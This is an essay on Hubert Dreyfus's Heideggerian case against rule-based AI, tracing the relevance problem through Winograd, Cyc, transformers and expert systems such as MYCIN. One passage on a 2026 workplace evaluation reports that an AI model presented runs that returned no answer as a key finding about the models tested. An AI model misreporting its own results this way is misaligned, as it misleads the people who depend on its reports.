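# Hubert Dreyfus's Being-in-the-World (1991) and its forecast that rule-based AI would fail

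## What the book says about computers, and what kind of prediction it is

Hubert Dreyfus's *Being-in-the-World* (1991) is a commentary on Division I of *Being and Time*, which the German philosopher Martin Heidegger published in 1927. In Division I, Heidegger describes ordinary life, in which people use tools, find their way around rooms and do what one normally does. Dreyfus discusses computers only in the introduction, one section of chapter 6 and scattered remarks elsewhere. There he argues that anyone who accepts Heidegger's description should expect artificial intelligence to fail if programmers build it by writing down facts and rules.

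The book grew out of lecture notes for Dreyfus's course at Berkeley, which first circulated in 1968 and which he revised for about twenty years. He was already a well-known opponent of AI when he began. As Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students at MIT had told Dreyfus that computers were making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, then hired him to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He concluded that their programs solved specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself. RAND released his report in 1965, over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus thus developed his notes on Heidegger and his criticism of AI during the same period, and by 1991 he could look back on a quarter of a century of AI research.

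### Symbols, rules and a hammer that is too heavy

Dreyfus's main target is cognitivism, the view that the mind works by processing internal symbols according to rules. Its counterpart in engineering is what Newell and Simon called a physical symbol system. By 1955 they had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the world, and that programs could serve as rules relating those features. They later proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quote their explanation of the two adjectives in a 1988 article, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that anything intelligent, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and by "sufficient" that engineers can organise any large enough symbol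 system so that it is intelligent. The rules are formal, which means that the machine handles a symbol by its form. In Brey's example, it processes the symbol "dog" with no insight into what the symbol means.

Heidegger starts instead with a person at work. He uses the word *Dasein* for the human way of being, or for a being that has it. A carpenter who is hammering well pays no attention to the hammer and needs no plan for each stroke. Dreyfus calls this coping, and he calls the hammer in use "available". It is a hammer only because there are also nails, boards, houses and people who want houses. Heidegger calls this web of uses and purposes significance. In Dreyfus's classroom example (p. 92), a teacher uses chalk to write on the blackboard, producing a chart that helps to explain Heidegger, and does all this in order to be a good teacher. The background is the skills and shared practices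 that let all this make sense. Being-in-the-world is the skilled, involved way people already live among such things before they stop to reflect.

Suppose the hammer is too heavy for the job. That is a fact about this hammer in this situation, and it stops being true if the carpenter turns to a bigger nail, even though the hammer hasn't changed. Philosophers have terms for "heavy" and "heavier than", but according to Dreyfus "no set of fixed logical relations" captures "too heavy for this job" (p. 78). If we ignore the job altogether, we can report that the hammer weighs 500 grams (p. 120). We are then describing an "occurrent" thing, a bare object with properties. Dreyfus thinks this weight is real and was there all along, and that science discovers it by leaving out every human purpose.

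A logician might respond to this by simply writing a longer relation, with places for the hammer, the job and the user. The dispute over AI is more or less about whether that would work.

### The five assumptions

In the introduction, Dreyfus lists five traditional assumptions that Heidegger wants to clear away (pp. 4–7). Two have little bearing on machines: that detached contemplation reveals reality better than involved practice does, and that a culture's meaning can be traced to individual minds. The other three were central to how people were trying to program computers.

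Explicitness is the assumption that people know and act by applying principles that they could eventually state. On Dreyfus's reading, Heidegger replies that everyday practices work only while they stay in the background. People can point them out to others who already share them, but cannot spell them out in so definite and context-free a way that they could be "represented in a computer" (p. 4). This rules out giving a machine a statement of the practices, but does not address whether a machine might pick them up by another route. A few pages later, Dreyfus comes closer to ruling out computers altogether when he writes that Heidegger does not aim to make the familiar so explicit that "a Martian or computer could come to know it" (p. 8).

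The next assumption is mental representation, the idea that a mind can perceive or use a thing only if it contains something that stands for it. Cognitivism is the "latest and strongest version" of this idea (p. 5), because it treats representations as formal, context-free symbols that explicit rules combine. Heidegger accepts that people sometimes have beliefs and plans in mind, but he thinks this happens mostly when something goes wrong, and against a background of coping that contains no mental representations. Dreyfus uses the example of making promises (p. 75). Someone practised at it needs no rule. If he breaks a promise, somebody may cite the rule that one must keep promises, but that rule holds only other things being equal. He may have been sick, or have seen that keeping his word would hurt someone. Any definition of "sick" would need exceptions of its own. People manage because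 they share a sense of what counts as an excuse, which the rule depends on but doesn't state.

Dreyfus calls the third assumption theoretical holism. Cognitivists fall back on it when challenged, granting that there is a background but arguing that it must consist of beliefs nobody has noticed and rules people follow without knowing it. Leibniz similarly wrote that a craftsman's unwritten practice is at bottom another theory. Seymour Papert of the MIT AI laboratory held that people ride bicycles and juggle by following theories (p. 86).

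Description alone cannot refute the claim that people think by following rules, since the rules are supposed to be unconscious, and Dreyfus admits that Heidegger has "no knock-down argument" (p. 86). Heidegger observes that a careful description of ongoing activity finds no mental states, and Dreyfus thinks this shifts the burden of proof. It shifts it only a little, because people are also unaware of how their eyes judge distance, yet something in the head is still doing it. Brey's account of symbolic AI also brings out that the claim that people think by rules is separate from the claim that rules can reproduce what people know. An engineer can give up the first claim and still try to write such rules, so Dreyfus needs a further argument to predict that the engineer will fail.

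### Why more properties do not give back a hammer

In chapter 6, Dreyfus writes that philosophers since Descartes have hoped to account for everything in terms of one basic kind of thing, material nature. Matter on its own has no uses, so the Cartesian takes an object with a certain shape and weight and adds the label "for hammering". But the Cartesian arrived at that bare object "precisely by stripping away significance" (p. 116), and the label is as context-free as the properties that remained. Dreyfus finds it highly implausible that adding up such items will restore a meaningful whole.

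Dreyfus develops this point in two ways (p. 117). First, suppose a description of a table includes the facts that people eat at it and sit at it. Somebody from traditional Japan who knew only this would not be able to cope with Western tables, or fully follow Western stories in which tables played their normal part. Each further fact would hold only other things being equal, and specifying those other things would require more facts with the same limitation. Second, a person's skill lets them enter a room ready for what rooms usually contain, whereas a computer running on rules and features has to construct the situation from data. Its programmer is like an anthropologist inventing rules for gift exchange, about how long to wait before giving something back and how different the return gift should be. Those rules depend on circumstances, and knowing the circumstances takes more of the same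 know-how. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, found a similar project endless. Dreyfus judges the task more harshly, calling it "not infinite but hopelessly misguided" (p. 118), because if common sense consists of readiness to respond, there is no body of facts to write down. His most concrete case came from a related difficulty, how a program finds the facts that matter at a given moment.

The part of the argument about stripping is weak on its own. A digital recording reduces a song to numbers, none of them musical, and a loudspeaker still reproduces the song. Dreyfus could answer that listeners bring their ears and habits to the recording, and that no engineer had to write down what makes it music. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on the claim that nobody can state know-how, and it is strongest against people who try to state it. Dreyfus himself applies the argument from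 skills only to computers "programmed as physical symbol systems" (p. 117), which excludes neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training.

A second gap is that the forecast about AI does not follow from the philosophy of being. It is a separate prediction about what programmers will be able to write down. Dreyfus comes close to pointing out this gap himself. He writes that natural science "tells us how hammers work but not what hammers are" (p. 113), and that Heidegger's question is about understanding, not causes (p. 123). He also allows that the causal powers of nature underlie Dasein itself, insofar as it has a body (p. 111). So something made of occurrent parts does cope with hammers, and a cognitivist could accept everything Heidegger says about what a hammer is and still expect a program to use a hammer.

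### How strong the forecast is, and when he made it

On page 120, Dreyfus writes that Heidegger "cannot prove" that formal models of everyday understanding must fail, but that once one has described the phenomena correctly, the cognitivist project "looks highly implausible". The description leads one to expect "just the impasse cognitivism faces today". Dreyfus is careful to point out Heidegger's caution. Heidegger had written that in formal treatment the content of everyday relations "may" be lost and that they "resist" mathematics, and Dreyfus prints "[sic]" after both words. He had been less careful in 1988, when Dreyfus and Dreyfus quoted the same passage with an ellipsis in place of "may" and wrote that the task had turned out harder than expected "as Heidegger predicted".

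The 1991 version of the forecast gives no date or probability. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) reports that the philosopher Michael Wheeler criticized him for making only negative predictions about AI research. Without a deadline, a negative prediction can be proved wrong only by a success. Dreyfus does name one such success in the book, saying it would have been "a severe blow" to Heidegger if rule-based expert systems had captured the skill of the experts they copied (p. 86).

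The book discusses AI's failures "today", so that part is hard to call a prediction. It explains what readers could already have known. Marvin Minsky, head of the MIT laboratory, had told a reporter in 1982 that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on, and Terry Winograd, whose programs Dreyfus discusses, had published his own doubts by 1984.

Dreyfus had, however, been forecasting trouble for AI since the 1960s, when the leaders of the field expected success. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky predicted in 1967 that the main problem would be solved within a generation. Newell, an opponent of Dreyfus, confirmed the early warning in his history of AI, which the Dreyfus brothers quote. He summarised Dreyfus's objection as the claim that analysing the context of human action into discrete elements "is doomed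 to failure", and added that the field had not engaged with it.

Dreyfus's reasons for the forecast kept changing. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, describes his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that the symbolic program would fail. At first he argued that relevance is holistic. By 1979 he was arguing that common sense is know-how. His brother then contributed an account of how people acquire skills, and for a while the two of them suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later called unconvincing. He writes that the finished position "predicted and explained" the decline of symbolic AI, but he deserves more credit for the prediction, which was early, public and unpopular. He developed the explanation while the failures were coming in, so it would tend to fit them.

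### Whose prediction it is

Heidegger wrote *Being and Time* well before digital computers existed, and the passages Dreyfus relies on are about Descartes. In one of them, Heidegger mocks the idea that adding "value-predicates", such as beautiful or useful, to a bare material thing could turn it into a thing of use. Dreyfus inserts "function predicates" in square brackets (p. 116), which lets him apply the passage to AI. The addition is reasonable, since Heidegger's own list includes "useful" and "useless", but it is Dreyfus's. Dreyfus is open about such additions. He writes "I have to speak for Heidegger here" when he argues that everyday coping comes before mental content (p. 85), and on computers he reports what Heidegger "could" or "would" say.

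Many Heidegger scholars think Dreyfus misrepresents Heidegger. Schalow (2004), in *How viable is Dreyfus's interpretation of Heidegger*, accuses the reading of pragmatism, of misunderstanding texts and of "anthropologism", which is roughly the mistake of turning a question about being into one about human beings. Lotz (2016), in *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality*, is more sympathetic and accepts the emphasis on practical life, but refers readers to an essay by William Blattner on why Heidegger is not a pragmatist. Blattner had studied with Dreyfus, helped him settle the translations in the 1991 book, and published the essay in a volume that Dreyfus co-edited. Other critics object that Heidegger was answering the philosophers of his own time, and that Dreyfus places him in a later debate about mental representation.

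Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger on shared practices is also disputed. Heidegger's term *das Man*, which Dreyfus translates as "the one", refers to the anonymous norms of what one does. Dreyfus's *Interpreting Heidegger on das Man* (1995) sets out the two sides. Taylor Carman takes the term to name the social norms that make everyday life intelligible, while Frederick Olafson takes it to name a distorted way of being with other people. If Olafson is right, Dreyfus has based intelligibility on something Heidegger regarded as a distortion.

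Dreyfus's best defence is Heidegger's lecture courses from 1925 to 1928, which were published decades after *Being and Time*. Dreyfus says in his preface that they confirmed his reading of the book as a systematic critique of Husserl, for whom the mind reaches objects through mental content. In the 1925 lectures Heidegger says that he sees a room as a whole, from which the furniture stands out, rather than taking in one thing after another and then assembling them (p. 103). This is hard to reconcile with the view that the mind builds its perception of a room out of features. The charge of pragmatism is about half right. Dreyfus says that Heidegger can be seen as radicalising the pragmatists (p. 6), but then separates him from them because Heidegger did not regard science as a mere instrument (p. 80).

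Hans Sluga, a Berkeley colleague, called Dreyfus's take on Heidegger "original and independent" in the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*. The description also fits the forecast, which is Dreyfus's own. His arguments about tables and gifts are just as strong even if his critics are right about Heidegger.

### The "degenerating research program"

Outside the 1991 book, Dreyfus described AI more harshly, as a "degenerating research program", a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. As Dreyfus explained it in 1992, such a program starts with impressive results in a limited domain and attracts followers as it spreads to similar problems. It then stagnates when it runs into important phenomena that keep resisting its methods, and researchers leave once a progressive alternative becomes available. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had already applied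 the label to symbol-based AI in 1988. It also heads the first section of Dreyfus's 2007 paper, where he recalls using Heidegger "as a guide" as he looked for signs of degeneration. The term does not appear in the introduction, the main AI passages or the index of the 1991 book, where Dreyfus writes of an "impasse".

Calling a research program degenerating implies that researchers should leave it for something better, and by 1992 Dreyfus could point to those leaving for neural networks. But that judgment describes a field's recent history, and a field at an impasse can recover. Douglas Lenat was then in the middle of Cyc, a ten-year project to write down common sense as millions of facts and rules, and he gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus conceded that unless he could defend his conviction that Cyc was doomed, critics could dismiss his talk of degeneration as "merely reporting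 a transient sociological phenomenon". In one of his arguments against Cyc, he asked how a machine holding all those facts would retrieve the few it needed to understand a single sentence.

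## Finding the relevant facts: from Winograd's programs to language models

One of Dreyfus's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know at once that she wanted the dog. If the second sentence instead says that she pressed her nose up against it, they know just as quickly that "it" is the window. A program working from written facts would need to find the relevant facts about glass, noses and what people like to own among everything else in its memory. This relevance problem is the 1991 book's central case against rule-based AI (pp. 117–119).

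### From the table to the dilemma

Dreyfus expects a cognitivist to say that a programmer could describe chairs, lamps and tables one at a time, then add how they relate to each other, and finally how they relate to people's skills and purposes (p. 116). He makes two arguments against this on Heidegger's behalf.

The argument from holism is the one about tables and the visitor from traditional Japan. Lamps are an even clearer example, because they need no particular shape, material or even job. Night-lights, streetlights and traffic lights are all lamps (p. 122). Rules have the same problem. "People sit down at tables to eat" fails at a buffet, and a rule about buffets will have exceptions too. The argument from skills is that people enter a room ready to deal with it, while a rule-based program has to reconstruct the room from data.

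A cognitivist could dismiss both arguments. Rules with exceptions may be good enough, since people also make mistakes at buffets, and a fast computer might rebuild the room before anyone noticed a delay. Dreyfus then combines the arguments into a dilemma (p. 118). If the programmer supplies facts without specifying when they are relevant, the program can't tell which to use. If she specifies their relevance, she does so by adding more facts and rules, which the program also has to search. It must find whatever could possibly be relevant, narrow that down to what is usually relevant in this type of situation, and then deduce what is relevant now. So "the more facts the computer is given the harder it is" to work out which ones matter.

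### A hammer, a wall and 160,000 paths

Dreyfus illustrates this with a hammer. A database might link "hammer" to nails, walls, houses, people, wood, iron, doorbells, strength-testing machines in circuses and murder weapons. Some invented numbers show how quickly the links multiply. Suppose every fact has 20 links and the program follows them for four steps. Suppose also that the programmer tries to help by adding five more links to each fact to indicate when that fact is relevant.

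| Steps from "hammer" | Paths with 20 links per fact | Paths with 25 links per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 400 | 625 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 390,625 |

The extra links more than double the number of four-step paths. They would help only if the program could use them to skip most of the other links, and to do that it would already need to have identified the situation it was in.

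A modern computer can run through 160,000 paths in a moment, so the number of paths is the weaker part of the argument. It is harder to say what the program should check for on each path. Somebody hanging a picture needs to know that hitting a hidden cable can give them a shock. Suppose the shock is four steps from "hammer", by way of wall, cable and current, while murder weapons, which are irrelevant to hanging a picture, are only one step away.

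### Winograd's time limit

Terry Winograd was the most prominent AI researcher to try to solve this problem and then give up. Around 1970, at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world. That world contained little besides blocks, so almost everything in it was relevant. Stories involve many more things, and by the mid-1970s Winograd was working with Daniel Bobrow on a language for storing general knowledge. They wrote that human reasoning depends on what is in focus at the moment, and that this is an important feature of thought, not just a limitation.

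As Dreyfus describes it, Winograd's solution was to limit how long the computer could search outwards from its starting point, hoping that the facts it reached in time would be the relevant ones. With the invented numbers, a program that checks one path per millisecond and stops after a second checks 1,000 paths: all the one-step and two-step paths, and 580 of the 8,000 three-step paths. It reaches the murder weapons but not the electric shock.

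Dreyfus objects that a person's context depends on what they were just doing and are about to do, not on whatever they can think of in a short time (p. 119). A carpenter who has just fitted a light switch is already careful about that stretch of wall. She carries that readiness into the next situation, while the computer has to build a substitute for the situation from scratch each time.

By 1984 Winograd was writing in *Scientific American* about how hard it is to formalise the commonsense background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant. Dreyfus reports that Winograd dropped the time limit, "lost faith" in AI and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. His change of mind is good evidence that the time limit failed, but weaker evidence for Heidegger's philosophy, because Winograd had been discussing philosophy with Dreyfus and had learned partly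 from him how to interpret the failure.

In the late 1990s, Winograd co-wrote the paper on PageRank with Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Rajeev Motwani. PageRank was a very successful way of finding relevant web pages, and Google's early search engine was built on it. It scores a page by the links to it from other pages. Nobody had to write rules about what matters, because millions of people had already shown what they thought was worth linking to.

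### What the logicians solved

Dreyfus uses the term "frame problem" for AI's inability to define the current situation (p. 119). John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who introduced the term in 1969, meant something narrower. They wanted to describe actions in logic and found that they also had to state everything an action doesn't change, for example that painting a wall doesn't move the cups. With 50 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might need nearly 5,000 such statements.

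One remedy is a default rule that as little changes as possible. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a flaw in the standard versions of it. If someone loads a gun, waits and fires, the rule permits a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives, because that story contains no more changes than the obvious one. Raymond Reiter published a cleaner solution in 1991, the same year as Dreyfus's book. For each fact *F*, the programmer writes one statement:

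*F* is true after an action if and only if the action makes *F* true, or *F* was true before and the action does not make it false.

The programmer lists the few actions that affect *F*, and every other action leaves it unchanged. A hundred statements replace the 5,000. Logicians can fairly complain that Dreyfus treated the frame problem as a standing failure in 1991, the same year a logician largely solved it.

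But Reiter's method requires someone to list in advance everything that can change each fact, which is feasible for a warehouse but much harder for a kitchen. It also doesn't identify which facts are relevant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had illustrated this problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that must get its spare battery out of a room with a bomb in it. Its designers teach it to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room, going through thousands of them one by one to ignore them, when the bomb goes off. With Reiter's statements, the robot could infer that the walls keep their colour, but it would still have to work out that the colour doesn't matter.

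### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was the largest attempt to write down common sense. It began in 1984 in Austin, Texas, with a ten-year plan, and it was still running when Lenat died in 2023. Yuxi Liu, who published a history of the project in 2025, counts about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars.

To help Cyc find relevant facts, Lenat's team divided its knowledge into contexts. "Dracula is a vampire" could be stored in one and "vampires do not exist" in another, and Cyc could search the right one for each query. The team also wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each designed to answer one kind of question quickly. Companies and hospitals paid for systems built on Cyc, so the search did not become hopeless in the way Dreyfus described. But the engineers kept it manageable by deciding in advance what kinds of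 question would come up, which is close to what he said they would have to do.

Cyc did not achieve its larger aim. Lenat had expected that once it held enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading, as a schoolchild does. It never did so on any scale, and Liu found no public evidence that it had general intelligence. Cyc may have been better than it looked, because Cycorp, the company that took over the project, was secretive and outsiders tested the system very little. Still, Dreyfus had been convinced that Cyc would fail to produce common sense, and four decades was ample time to test his forecast.

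### How a transformer weighs context

Current language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. It then lets the tokens influence one another through an operation called attention:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

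The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three trained tables to get three new lists, a query, a key and a value. *Q*, *K* and *V* are these lists stacked with one row per token. *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, so a good match gets a high score. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d*ₖ, the number of entries in a key, stops them from growing just because the lists are long. For each token, softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by *V* then gives each token a mixture of the values, made up mostly of those with high weights.

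In the Mary example, by the time the model processes "it", earlier layers have already mixed in information from "wanted". If the query for "it" then scores 2 against "dog" and 0 against "window" (invented scores), and we ignore the other words, softmax gives the dog a weight of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the window 0.12. If Mary instead pressed her nose up against it, the query is different and the window can get the higher weight. A real model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and over many layers, and its weights are rarely so easy to interpret. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) describes each head as having its own learned criterion of relevance. No programmer writes the criterion, so there is no further rule for when to apply it.

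The fact that people like to own dogs isn't in the sentence. The model learned it in training and stores it across the same weights that process everything else, so it doesn't search a list to find it. Processing a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the training text contained a thousand facts about hammers or a million. More training changes the values of the weights but doesn't add more weights, although a network of a given size can hold only so much. Dreyfus's claim that more facts make relevance harder to compute is false for knowledge stored this way.

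Within the prompt, though, the model does compare every token with every other. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each head makes about half a million comparisons in each layer, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. This is a kind of search, but it needs no rules about what is relevant.

Dreyfus's argument was about computers running on rules and features, so none of this contradicts it. He had also written that people's readiness for a situation is "shaped by years of experience with how situations typically evolve" (p. 119), which loosely describes training. But on the same page he concluded more broadly that it looks as though one cannot build up the phenomenon of world "out of meaningless elements". A network's individual weights are almost meaningless. If the test is whether a machine can find what matters in an ordinary sentence, the broader conclusion was wrong.

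### The test named after Winograd

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of exactly that, using pronoun puzzles modelled on an example of Winograd's from the early 1970s. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big. "It" is the trophy, but with "small" in place of "big", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque wanted puzzles that people find trivial but a program could not solve by looking up which words tend to go together. "Too big" is very like Dreyfus's "too heavy for this job", since a trophy is too big only for a particular suitcase.

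Programs did badly on Winograd schema puzzles for several years. The best entrant in a 2016 contest got 58 percent, not far above guessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71 percent on the standard set of 273 puzzles in 2019, and later that year a model trained on some 40,000 similar puzzles reached 90 percent. GPT-3 got 88 percent in 2020 without special training on such puzzles. People score between about 92 and 97 percent.

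Some of the puzzles were easier than Levesque intended. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can work out what "it" means just from "racing car" appearing near "fast" in its training text. Many puzzles were also on the web and could have been in the models' training data, although GPT-3's score fell by less than three points when OpenAI removed the suspect ones. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave models credit only for solving both versions of a puzzle, and scores dropped considerably. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had beaten the test and concluded that it had not measured common sense very well.

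These doubts were serious in 2020 but are less so now. People give models whole books and large programs to work on, and a model that kept losing track of what "it" meant would be useless for that.

### What models still miss

Irrelevant material can still cause a model to make mistakes. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added stray remarks to maths problems. One remark, that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from models trained to reason step by step. Softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant text always has some influence, though this alone can't explain so large an increase in errors.

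Models can also miss relevant facts in a long text. Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one sentence in a long text and asked questions that shared no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. Most of the dozen or so models they tested did less than half as well on texts of 32,000 tokens as on short ones, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99 percent to 70. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do much better.

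A test by the research group Epoch AI came closer to ordinary work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Two of the mistakes were about relevance. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and let them produce so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a chart with far too much information in it, though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow and Epoch's designer had made a simple one. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because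 Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard and that they had trouble picking out the key findings on research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra shows the same weakness in use, solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. He had thought this sort of trouble was over. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in some areas, but no longer because of simple errors.

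Dreyfus expected a program to get stuck sorting through its facts. These models finish the task but sometimes emphasise the wrong thing. Part of the relevance problem therefore remains, since they still sometimes fail to pick out what matters. But the weakness varies a lot between models that are otherwise about equally capable, and at least one model seems to have got worse in this respect. The weakness therefore seems to come more from how companies train their models than from a limit on what computers can do.

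### Computing relevance and caring about it

Shakeri, a data scientist who interprets machine learning through Heidegger, accepts most of this, including that attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. But he objects that the model calculates relevance without caring about anything. A carpenter minds where the cable is because she could be electrocuted. A model may give one reading of a sentence a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, but it has nothing at stake in either. Shakeri thinks it therefore can't recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability.

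Shakeri may be right that models don't care, but he has changed the question from whether a machine can do the task to what it is doing when it does it. Dreyfus's 1991 argument was about performance. He said that the search for relevant facts would become hopelessly difficult, and he offered Winograd's failure as evidence. "Having to program computers keeps one honest," he wrote (p. 119). If failed programs counted in Heidegger's favour, successful ones must also count as evidence.

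Shakeri's one claim about behaviour is that the lack of care explains why these systems can't recognise certain kinds of mistake or ask whether they are pursuing the right goal. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment fits that description. But Fable 5.2, which on his account cares no more than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 17 points higher on the same work.

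## Expert skill: rule-based systems, chess programs and driverless cars

In chapter 4, Dreyfus makes the book's most testable claim, that "no expert system can do as well as the experts" who supplied its rules (p. 86). An expert system is a program that gives advice in one specialised field, using rules that programmers have collected from experts. Deciding which facts are relevant is much less of a problem in such a field, because a program that recommends antibiotics can ignore most facts about everyday life. If written rules could match human skill anywhere, they should have done so in these fields.

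### How an expert system worked

MYCIN, the best-known example, came out of Stanford in the 1970s and advised doctors on treating serious infections. Its builders questioned specialists, wrote down what they heard as several hundred if-then rules, tried the program on old cases and went back to the specialists when it got one wrong. One rule, in ordinary English, is that if an organism is gram-negative (it doesn't keep a certain violet stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. When a second rule pointed to the same organism, MYCIN combined the two strengths:

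combined strength = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

If one MYCIN rule supports a conclusion with a certainty of 0.6 and a second supports it with 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.8, because the second rule removes half of the doubt that the first one left. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. It looked for rules that would settle it and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

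### Skills as theories nobody has written down

Dreyfus cared about these programs because their success would have confirmed Leibniz's view that skills are unwritten theories. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas still held in 1981 that people can in principle turn know-how into "know-that", meaning knowledge they can state. Papert thought people would learn to ride a bicycle more easily by following the steps of a bike-riding program.

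Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck used the example of tying shoelaces. A child has to think hard about each step but an adult doesn't, which they explained by saying that the adult's knowledge has been "compiled", like code that is ready to run. On this view the rules are still at work in the adult's head, so a program that ran an expert's rules faster and without forgetting any should do at least as well as the expert. Dreyfus thought that expert systems had failed this test, and that the burden of proof therefore lay with people who believe in the hidden rules. In his view Dennett, for instance, could no longer assume that somebody making a turkey sandwich is forming beliefs about how well turkey sticks to bread.

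Feigenbaum's alternative explanation was that experts do have rules but are bad at reporting them. A program missing half the rules would fail in much the same way as a program written to capture a skill that has no rules, so we can't tell from the failures alone whether he or Dreyfus was right. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck also reported a difficulty for their own side. When they suggested a rule to an expert, the expert usually replied that it was true, but that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't.

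In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers gave a five-stage account of skill that would explain this reply. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* illustrates the stages with driving. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver has too much to attend to, so she picks a goal, such as arriving quickly, and uses it to decide what to ignore. A proficient driver feels that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down without having to decide. If a programmer asks this expert for her rules, she can only go back to the ones she learned as a beginner, so a program running them will be "at best competent".

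### MYCIN against the specialists

While working on *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers made an even stronger forecast in *Mindless Machines* (1984), that no program using rules taken from experts "will ever surpass those experts". Their best evidence was a test of INTERNIST-I, a program for general medical diagnosis. Of the 43 diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed in 19 patients, the program missed 18, hospital doctors missed 15 and a group of medical experts missed eight.

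The article also mentions MYCIN, but not the test MYCIN had passed five years earlier. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave the same written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one prescriber was a program.

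The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, the best of them got 62.5, and the student got 30. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, which only three of the five specialists did.

The gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the program was about as good as the best specialist and no better. Ten cases is also a small sample. Dreyfus could have added that his sentence is about the experts whose rules a program runs, and that nobody who took the test had worked on MYCIN. That would be a weak defence, since three of the Stanford specialists had published enough on meningitis to qualify as judges.

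Dreyfus could have replied more convincingly that everyone, including MYCIN, worked from a written summary by someone who had already examined the patient and decided what to record. In one case, an important clue was a purple rash, which MYCIN could use only because a doctor had noticed it, although it would have chosen the same treatment from the patient's age and spinal fluid alone. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, and the blog post *real doctoring more about perception* (2017) points to the same limitation, that the program had book knowledge but couldn't talk to patients or examine anything.

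Another medical program provides better support for Dreyfus's account of skill, although he doesn't discuss it in the book. In 1972, David Leaper and colleagues in Leeds tried a program on 472 patients with acute abdominal pain. It was right 82 percent of the time when it used probabilities estimated by clinicians, and 91 percent when it used the records of 600 earlier patients. Unaided doctors were right about 80 percent of the time. The records were more useful than the clinicians' estimates, as the Dreyfus brothers would have expected, but even with those estimates the program did slightly better than the doctors.

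Dreyfus's sentence on page 86 was therefore too strong. He could safely have written that expert systems usually fell short of the best experts and needed a person to make the observations. Dreyfus and Dreyfus came closer to this view in about 1997, when they granted that programs such as MYCIN performed impressively in their narrow areas.

### What Dreyfus predicted about chess

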